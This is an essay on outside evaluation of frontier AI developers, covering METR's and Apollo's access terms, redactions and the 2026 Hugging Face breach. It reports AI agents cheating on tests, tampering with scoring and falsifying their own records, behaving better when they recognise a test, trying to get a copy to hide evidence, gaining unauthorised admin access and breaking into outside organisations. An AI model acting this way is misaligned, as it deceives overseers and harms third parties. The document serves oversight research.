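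Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how remarks about being in a test affected its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed these remarks, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a second comparison, which started from a different baseline, they inserted such remarks, and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. If the model's behaviour without the remarks is closer to its behaviour in ordinary use, the rate in the unedited test was only a little over half the true rate. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have made these comparisons, because they require control over the model's reasoning.

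A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test recognition 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model put such recognition into words 0.8 per cent of the time. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this recognition. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with tests in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

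This strengthens the case for internal access because the usual remedy for a weak black-box test, asking more questions, fails if the model recognises the test. The model will keep behaving well, just as more laboratory tests of a Volkswagen would have kept showing clean exhaust. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw chain of thought and internal activity, permission to retrain it, and versions with weaker safety training. It also wants them to be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing test recognition.

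Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because the access it is asking for would help its business. Its figures also don't fully support its advice that evaluators should assume test recognition is always present and always affects the result. The measured rates for Mythos Preview are low, although the tools may have missed some cases, and the large effect comes from one model in one set of tests. The tools can also produce misleading results. In AuditBench, pushing models towards honesty made them confess to faults that nobody had planted. Suppressing the signals associated with tests might similarly cause misbehaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. To rule this out, an evaluator could suppress unrelated signals to the same degree and check that the model's behaviour does not change.

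Besides examining a model's internals, an evaluator could study how it behaves with real users, who are not testing it, much as the engineers who caught Volkswagen tested the car outside the laboratory. For most models the developer holds the records of this use, so the evaluator would still need access, but to logs instead of weights. Comparing the logs with test results would show whether the model behaved better in tests, and examining its internals could then help explain why.

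### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers have no list of natural faults, so they have not compared planted faults with a large set of them. How researchers plant a fault can change which tools succeed. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained some of their models almost entirely on conversations about the secret. This left such strong traces in the models' internal activity that tools for reading that activity looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The advantage shrank after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

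Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have the same weakness, since training on a narrow behaviour tends to alter a small and recognisable part of a model. A fault that emerges gradually over long training may be more widely spread and harder to find. If so, their experiment favoured internal tools, yet the black-box tools still performed better. But planted faults could also put internal tools at a disadvantage. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbagging models had learned to give poor answers almost as a reflex, without representing this as deception. A model that was deliberately working out how to mislead its examiners might show clearer internal signs of deception, and might even describe its plan in its chain of thought.

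Accidental sandbagging may be easier to spot than these planted versions, because the red team built its models specifically to defeat the blue team's methods. But retraining may work less well on a model that resists it, for instance by performing well only when it recognises that it is being trained. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers. An evaluator could not use retraining, their most successful method, on tasks such as open-ended research where nobody can write a correct answer to train on.

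Unlike most evaluators, the blue teams also knew that somebody had probably planted a fault, and in the sandbagging games they knew what kind. An evaluator of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find, and may reasonably stop looking after a week without results. None of these games tested how long evaluators keep searching when the model probably has no fault.

None of these experiments varied the auditors' independence either. The red team did not choose the blue team, pay it or edit its report, and the organisers rewarded the blue team for the right answer. Even so, the sandbagging team seems to have adjusted its stated confidence to fit the scoring rule, although no money was at stake. Researchers could test the effect of independence by giving two groups of auditors the same access to the same models and letting the red team decide which members of one group to hire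 for the next round, which would be paid.

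## What outside evaluators have found at frontier AI companies

Unlike the blue teams in the auditing games, an evaluator at a frontier AI company depends on people who may not welcome what it finds. METR has done this work repeatedly since 2023, and it often discloses what the company let it see and what the company could remove from its text in return.

METR accepts model access and free usage from developers but no payment for its work, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers therefore lack the financial leverage that Gujarat's factories had over the auditors they paid, but METR still depends on each developer to grant it access for future evaluations.

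### Evaluating a model with and without its developer

On 26 June 2026, METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one case its intermediate submission included code that exposed the task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, and the estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

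| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, and scoring it as a success assumes it could, but neither assumption is safe. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several of the longer tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

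METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR depended more on OpenAI's data because cheating had spoiled its own measurement.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

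OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since training could have taught that model to evade monitoring. METR thought settling this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, so an ordinary test before release could not do it.

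Three of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists up to September 2026 had no company involvement. All three covered models from Chinese developers, including a joint evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. Anyone can download many of these developers' models, so an evaluator can run them on its own computers, read the full reasoning text and publish without approval. This may be as good as a partnership with the developer for measuring a time horizon.

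But METR could not ask those developers how they had trained their models, and it could not test the models before release. If DeepSeek's staff had caught their own agents hiding evidence, METR would have had no way to find out. The two evaluations cannot show which arrangement detects more wrongdoing, because METR ran them on different models a year apart. The independent method also works less well for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developer keeps the weights private and decides who may read the raw chain of thought.

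### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also done narrower work for Anthropic, checking whether the evidence supports the company's written case that its models pose little risk. The first such case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argues that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was low.

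The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by its own stress-testing team and samples of data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought. A model penalised for such thoughts may learn to stop writing them without changing how it acts.

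Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding it. Testing the model would probably not have exposed the error, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model. This supports Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors need to question staff as well as examine systems.

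Bowman and colleagues write that the exercise led Anthropic to change its training to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor. Grading pressure on the chain of thought was still a problem a year later. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists it among the subjects of the company's August 2026 report.

METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched those answers. By publication it had interviewed one, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. Those estimates helped support the claim that the newer models were not dramatically more capable. When it announced the review, METR said it had to assume good faith for many of the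 company's claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the process.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. It also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which METR considered small and justified. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft. This is partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, so METR had more effect than the published review shows.

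In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found the evidence about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally clear. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and had cited a survey of how its staff used them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

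METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it fully automated the work. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is the weaker evidence, because a company that had automated part of its research might not announce it.

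The May review shows that METR will publish an unfavourable judgement of a company's argument. A company can accept such criticism fairly easily when the reviewer agrees with its conclusion, but it would have more to lose from a judgement that one of its models was dangerous.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report using only the internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of METR's review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators wider access.

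Reviewers who have only the company's document can find gaps and weak reasoning in it, but they are unlikely to find evidence the company left out. Carlisle was in much the same position when he had only a manuscript. The veto creates a separate problem for readers, because a vetoed review never appears, whereas METR can mark or describe a redaction. Readers therefore see only the reviews the company allowed under such terms.

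METR had much more information when it reviewed another section of the same August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data that Anthropic shared. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

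*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes METR's related study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models, and it was larger than METR's own researchers had expected.

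Access therefore seems to have changed the finding. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR said that the company had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Readers learned that METR was more concerned than they might have guessed, but could not see all of its reasons. Shlegeris's term "evidence-laundering" fits this case, although METR disclosed that evidence was missing.

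### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

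METR organized its evidence around whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months. The July breach of Hugging Face was close to what METR had described, except that OpenAI had launched the agents itself and lost track of what they were doing.

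To handle confidential evidence, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could use when it wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after receiving their comments, but no company had the right to approve the final text. This gave METR more editorial independence than it had in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the text.

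The companies could still influence the report by withdrawing, which any of them could do without explanation before approving the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth started and then withdrew. If a company withdraws because of an embarrassing finding, a report on the remaining companies makes the industry look safer than it is.

Companies could also redact facts about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR writes that some interesting supporting details were redacted without notice to readers. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected these decisions.

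METR stands by its conclusions, and a cautious evaluator might have dropped the weaker claims anyway. But readers can't tell whether METR left out a given claim because it was unsure of the evidence or because it wanted to protect its relationship with the company.

METR's website lists a second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026. METR has also taken part in stress tests of monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, which exposed new vulnerabilities. But according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

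### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

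The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually did so, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat.

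Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read a paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They tried to replace the target programs with weaker ones, interfere with the scoring and falsify their own records. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

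Before the investigators' report came out, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. But the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked. They could tell because they had the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its systems, but would have had much more trouble finding out why. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

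#### How complete the records were

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

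On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had thought it meant a stage of some project. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood one of the main organisers.

Wijk and colleagues then checked the larger set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. This check is good at detecting accidental gaps but weaker at detecting deliberate omission, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, much as Facebook supplied both sets of figures that Giglietto compared.

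The agents had tampered with some of the records too. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious trials, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to notice. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered it in any important way, but could not rule this out.

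Evaluators normally worry that a company may have doctored its records, but here an honest company could still have handed over false ones. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure, because those systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

#### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked selected passages themselves.

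Wijk and colleagues found these agents often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators worry that such summaries gave them too favourable a picture of the behaviour they were investigating.

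GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using it to examine the conduct of its own copies. They did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Having another developer's model review some of the same transcripts could have tested for bias, but OpenAI would have had to let another company's system read its confidential records.

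#### What the investigators could not examine or publish

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could not question the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

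OpenAI also chose the period, which began on 26 June, when, according to the company, a model first gained administrator access to the software store. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, and in it was reassured by OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR's June summary does not mention the message boards. Outside readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had not yet noticed them, did not tell METR, or told METR in confidence.

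OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the general terms of their work. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

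They also write that they knew they risked discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

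The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted a more complete inquiry, in which investigators would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

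### Who first noticed the incidents of 2026

Outside evaluators explained much of the Hugging Face breach, but they did not discover it. The table shows how this and two other cases were discovered.

| Incident | Who first noticed | Records that revealed it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's security team; OpenAI says it noticed too | Activity on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
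| Anthropic models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, months later in the earliest case | More than 141,000 past test runs | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki, May | Unclear; OpenAI apparently knew long before the public | Edits to the wiki | Public in September, apparently not through prompt disclosure by OpenAI |

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Freedman and Hadfield write that the public knows of such failures only because the companies involved chose to reveal them. If they mean only the AI developers, that claim is too strong for this case, because the victim had its own reasons to disclose the attack and did so first.

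It fits Anthropic's case better. BTW, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had broken into three organisations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests and operated the test machines, had left the machines connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. BTW does not report that Irregular noticed the break-ins either.

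Evidence of the earliest breach had been in the test records since April, but Anthropic found it only when another company's trouble gave it a reason to look. Arthur Andersen's collapse prompted a similar search of its former clients' accounts. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records might have found the breaches sooner, but only if it had thought to search more than 141,000 runs for them.

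The wiki case is less clear. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months without disclosing it. In late May the agents had imitated one of the wiki's administrators by registering a nearly identical username that contained a single Cyrillic letter. Moody also writes that agents invented human identities during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute published its own account, so evaluators can have embarrassing incidents to report too. Freedman and Hadfield name Meta as another company that disclosed a failure but do not say who noticed it.

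The few cases in the table show that victims notice some attacks and miss others, and that a developer can hold the evidence for months without looking at it. They don't show what share of incidents anyone detects, or whether developers are more forthcoming than outsiders. Suppose developers noticed 20 incidents and disclosed five, while outsiders noticed two and disclosed both. A table of known incidents would list more disclosures by developers than by outsiders, even though developers had kept 15 incidents to themselves.

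The missing cases also limit what the table can show about independent evaluators. None of them first detected an incident in the table, but Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution could have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches if the companies had kept quiet. (Freedman runs an organisation called Fathom, and the article supports a bill in Congress to license independent verifiers.) In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had learned much of what it knew from records that developers chose to share.

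An outside team could estimate how many incidents have gone unreported by searching a random sample of every developer's test records, including those of companies that have reported nothing. This would be similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. The Hugging Face investigators also sampled messages at random, but only to check the records of an already known incident.

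## The terms on which AI evaluators now work

An evaluator would need each developer's consent to search a sample of its records. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to open their companies further to outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, and his company soon added that they should have "editorial independence".

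OpenAI had previously offered much less. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said that evaluators had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It reported their findings in its own system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, "where possible and relevant". In June 2026, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for what it wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol.

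### What each side asked for

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the promises meant. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

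Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it sought to approve full texts and said it redacted confidential information. Redaction may differ little from approval in practice, because a company that decides what counts as confidential can remove the evidence for a conclusion without removing the conclusion itself. Reuters also saw a contract whose terms can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

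OpenAI had published its own conditions on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cover four areas of testing and seven principles, including time for the company to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Security researchers often give software companies such a period, since publishing a flaw immediately could help attackers. But the period needs a fixed end, or a company could delay publication by delaying the repair.

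More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. They would also assess whether the developer's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators running their own experiments should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar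 questions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages from their work, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

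Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. METR said in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work. This is a considerable change from the older terms, which gave the company a veto and still applied to the review METR published five days later.

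Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Each exclusion has an obvious justification, but those for architecture and privilege could hide something an evaluator needs. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, an evaluator who relied on the chain of thought would want to know. A company that asks its lawyers to direct an inquiry into an incident can sometimes claim privilege over the resulting documents.

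SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A company may reasonably want to see how an unfamiliar evaluator handles secrets before sharing more of them. But the prospect of moving up a tier could influence an evaluator much as future fees influence auditors in DeAngelo's account, because the company under review decides who moves up.

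Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty's work will include evaluating models, adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended, but Anthropic said at the time that access and reporting were still under discussion. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success because the two companies have a partnership, announced in December 2025, to sell Claude to large businesses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited such ties for financial auditors. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" if people are to trust what evaluators report.

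### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
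| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, including during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Under terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in a commentary of 28 November, Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The team is testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

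For the first stage, OpenAI is giving Apollo selected models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), training data, test results and behaviour flagged by its monitors. Apollo cannot tell from flagged behaviour alone what the monitors missed. METR's agreement handles this better because it lets METR sample records from the training run to look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors overlooked. METR can also set its own priorities within the run.

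METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR could examine the largest run thoroughly and learn nothing about an incident in a different run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the test's scope.

Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and a second of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Under its publication limit, Transluce could not publish a finding that OpenAI's tests had missed misbehaviour in an unreleased research model. That could matter a great deal, because such a model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

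Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire's owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer.

### How the terms compare

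METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI are the best documented arrangements. Details of METR's position come from Reuters and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | By Anthropic | By OpenAI |
| Pay | None, because METR accepts no compensation | OpenAI's general policy allows money or computing credit |
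| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about covert misbehaviour |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with three exclusions | Selected models, data and records |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
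| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with restrictions on what staff have said |
| Right to object publicly | METR can question redactions without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months |

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's general policy on outside testing. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised it, payment does not depend on an evaluator's results.

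Apollo says that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful if someone can enforce it. A finding about a training method could be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and OpenAI could honestly cite commercial sensitivity as its reason for a redaction. OpenAI's announcement includes a procedure for disputes, as well as rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

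The largest difference is in scope. METR can publish conclusions about Anthropic's practices, whereas Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules and commitments. An assessor could find no fault with OpenAI's models even if staff routinely skipped a required review.

Critics also compared the agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. By the standard of employee-like access, OpenAI has not kept the promise. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, said that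 in his last week there he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already granted.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would see some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and monitoring systems. Even with these limits, the assessors should learn far more than someone who can only query a finished model. Mowshowitz welcomes the work for that reason but insists it falls short of what Altman promised.

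### What staff can tell an evaluator

Apollo's rule on employees' statements could affect what it finds as well as what it publishes. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to finish a training run. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are missing, Apollo can report only that the company declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

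Asking for confirmation should reduce false alarms, since an employee may be mistaken or may pass on a rumour. A formal statement also commits the company to an account that later evidence could contradict. But companies can be mistaken too, as Anthropic was when METR first asked about its training.

Asking for confirmation could also expose the source, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only three people knew about the monitor, their managers could probably guess who had mentioned it. An engineer who expects this may say nothing, and then Apollo will not know to look at the logs. Employees' tips expose many workplace frauds, so an evaluator could miss a lot if staff stay silent.

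Contact with staff outside the approved group is even harder. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request statements about things they learn informally. Apollo can seek more information this way, but it can't speak confidentially with an employee who fears the company's reaction.

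OpenAI's employees had recent reason for such fear. About a week before the dispute became public on 8 October, the company dismissed three safety staff, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account that a manager told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

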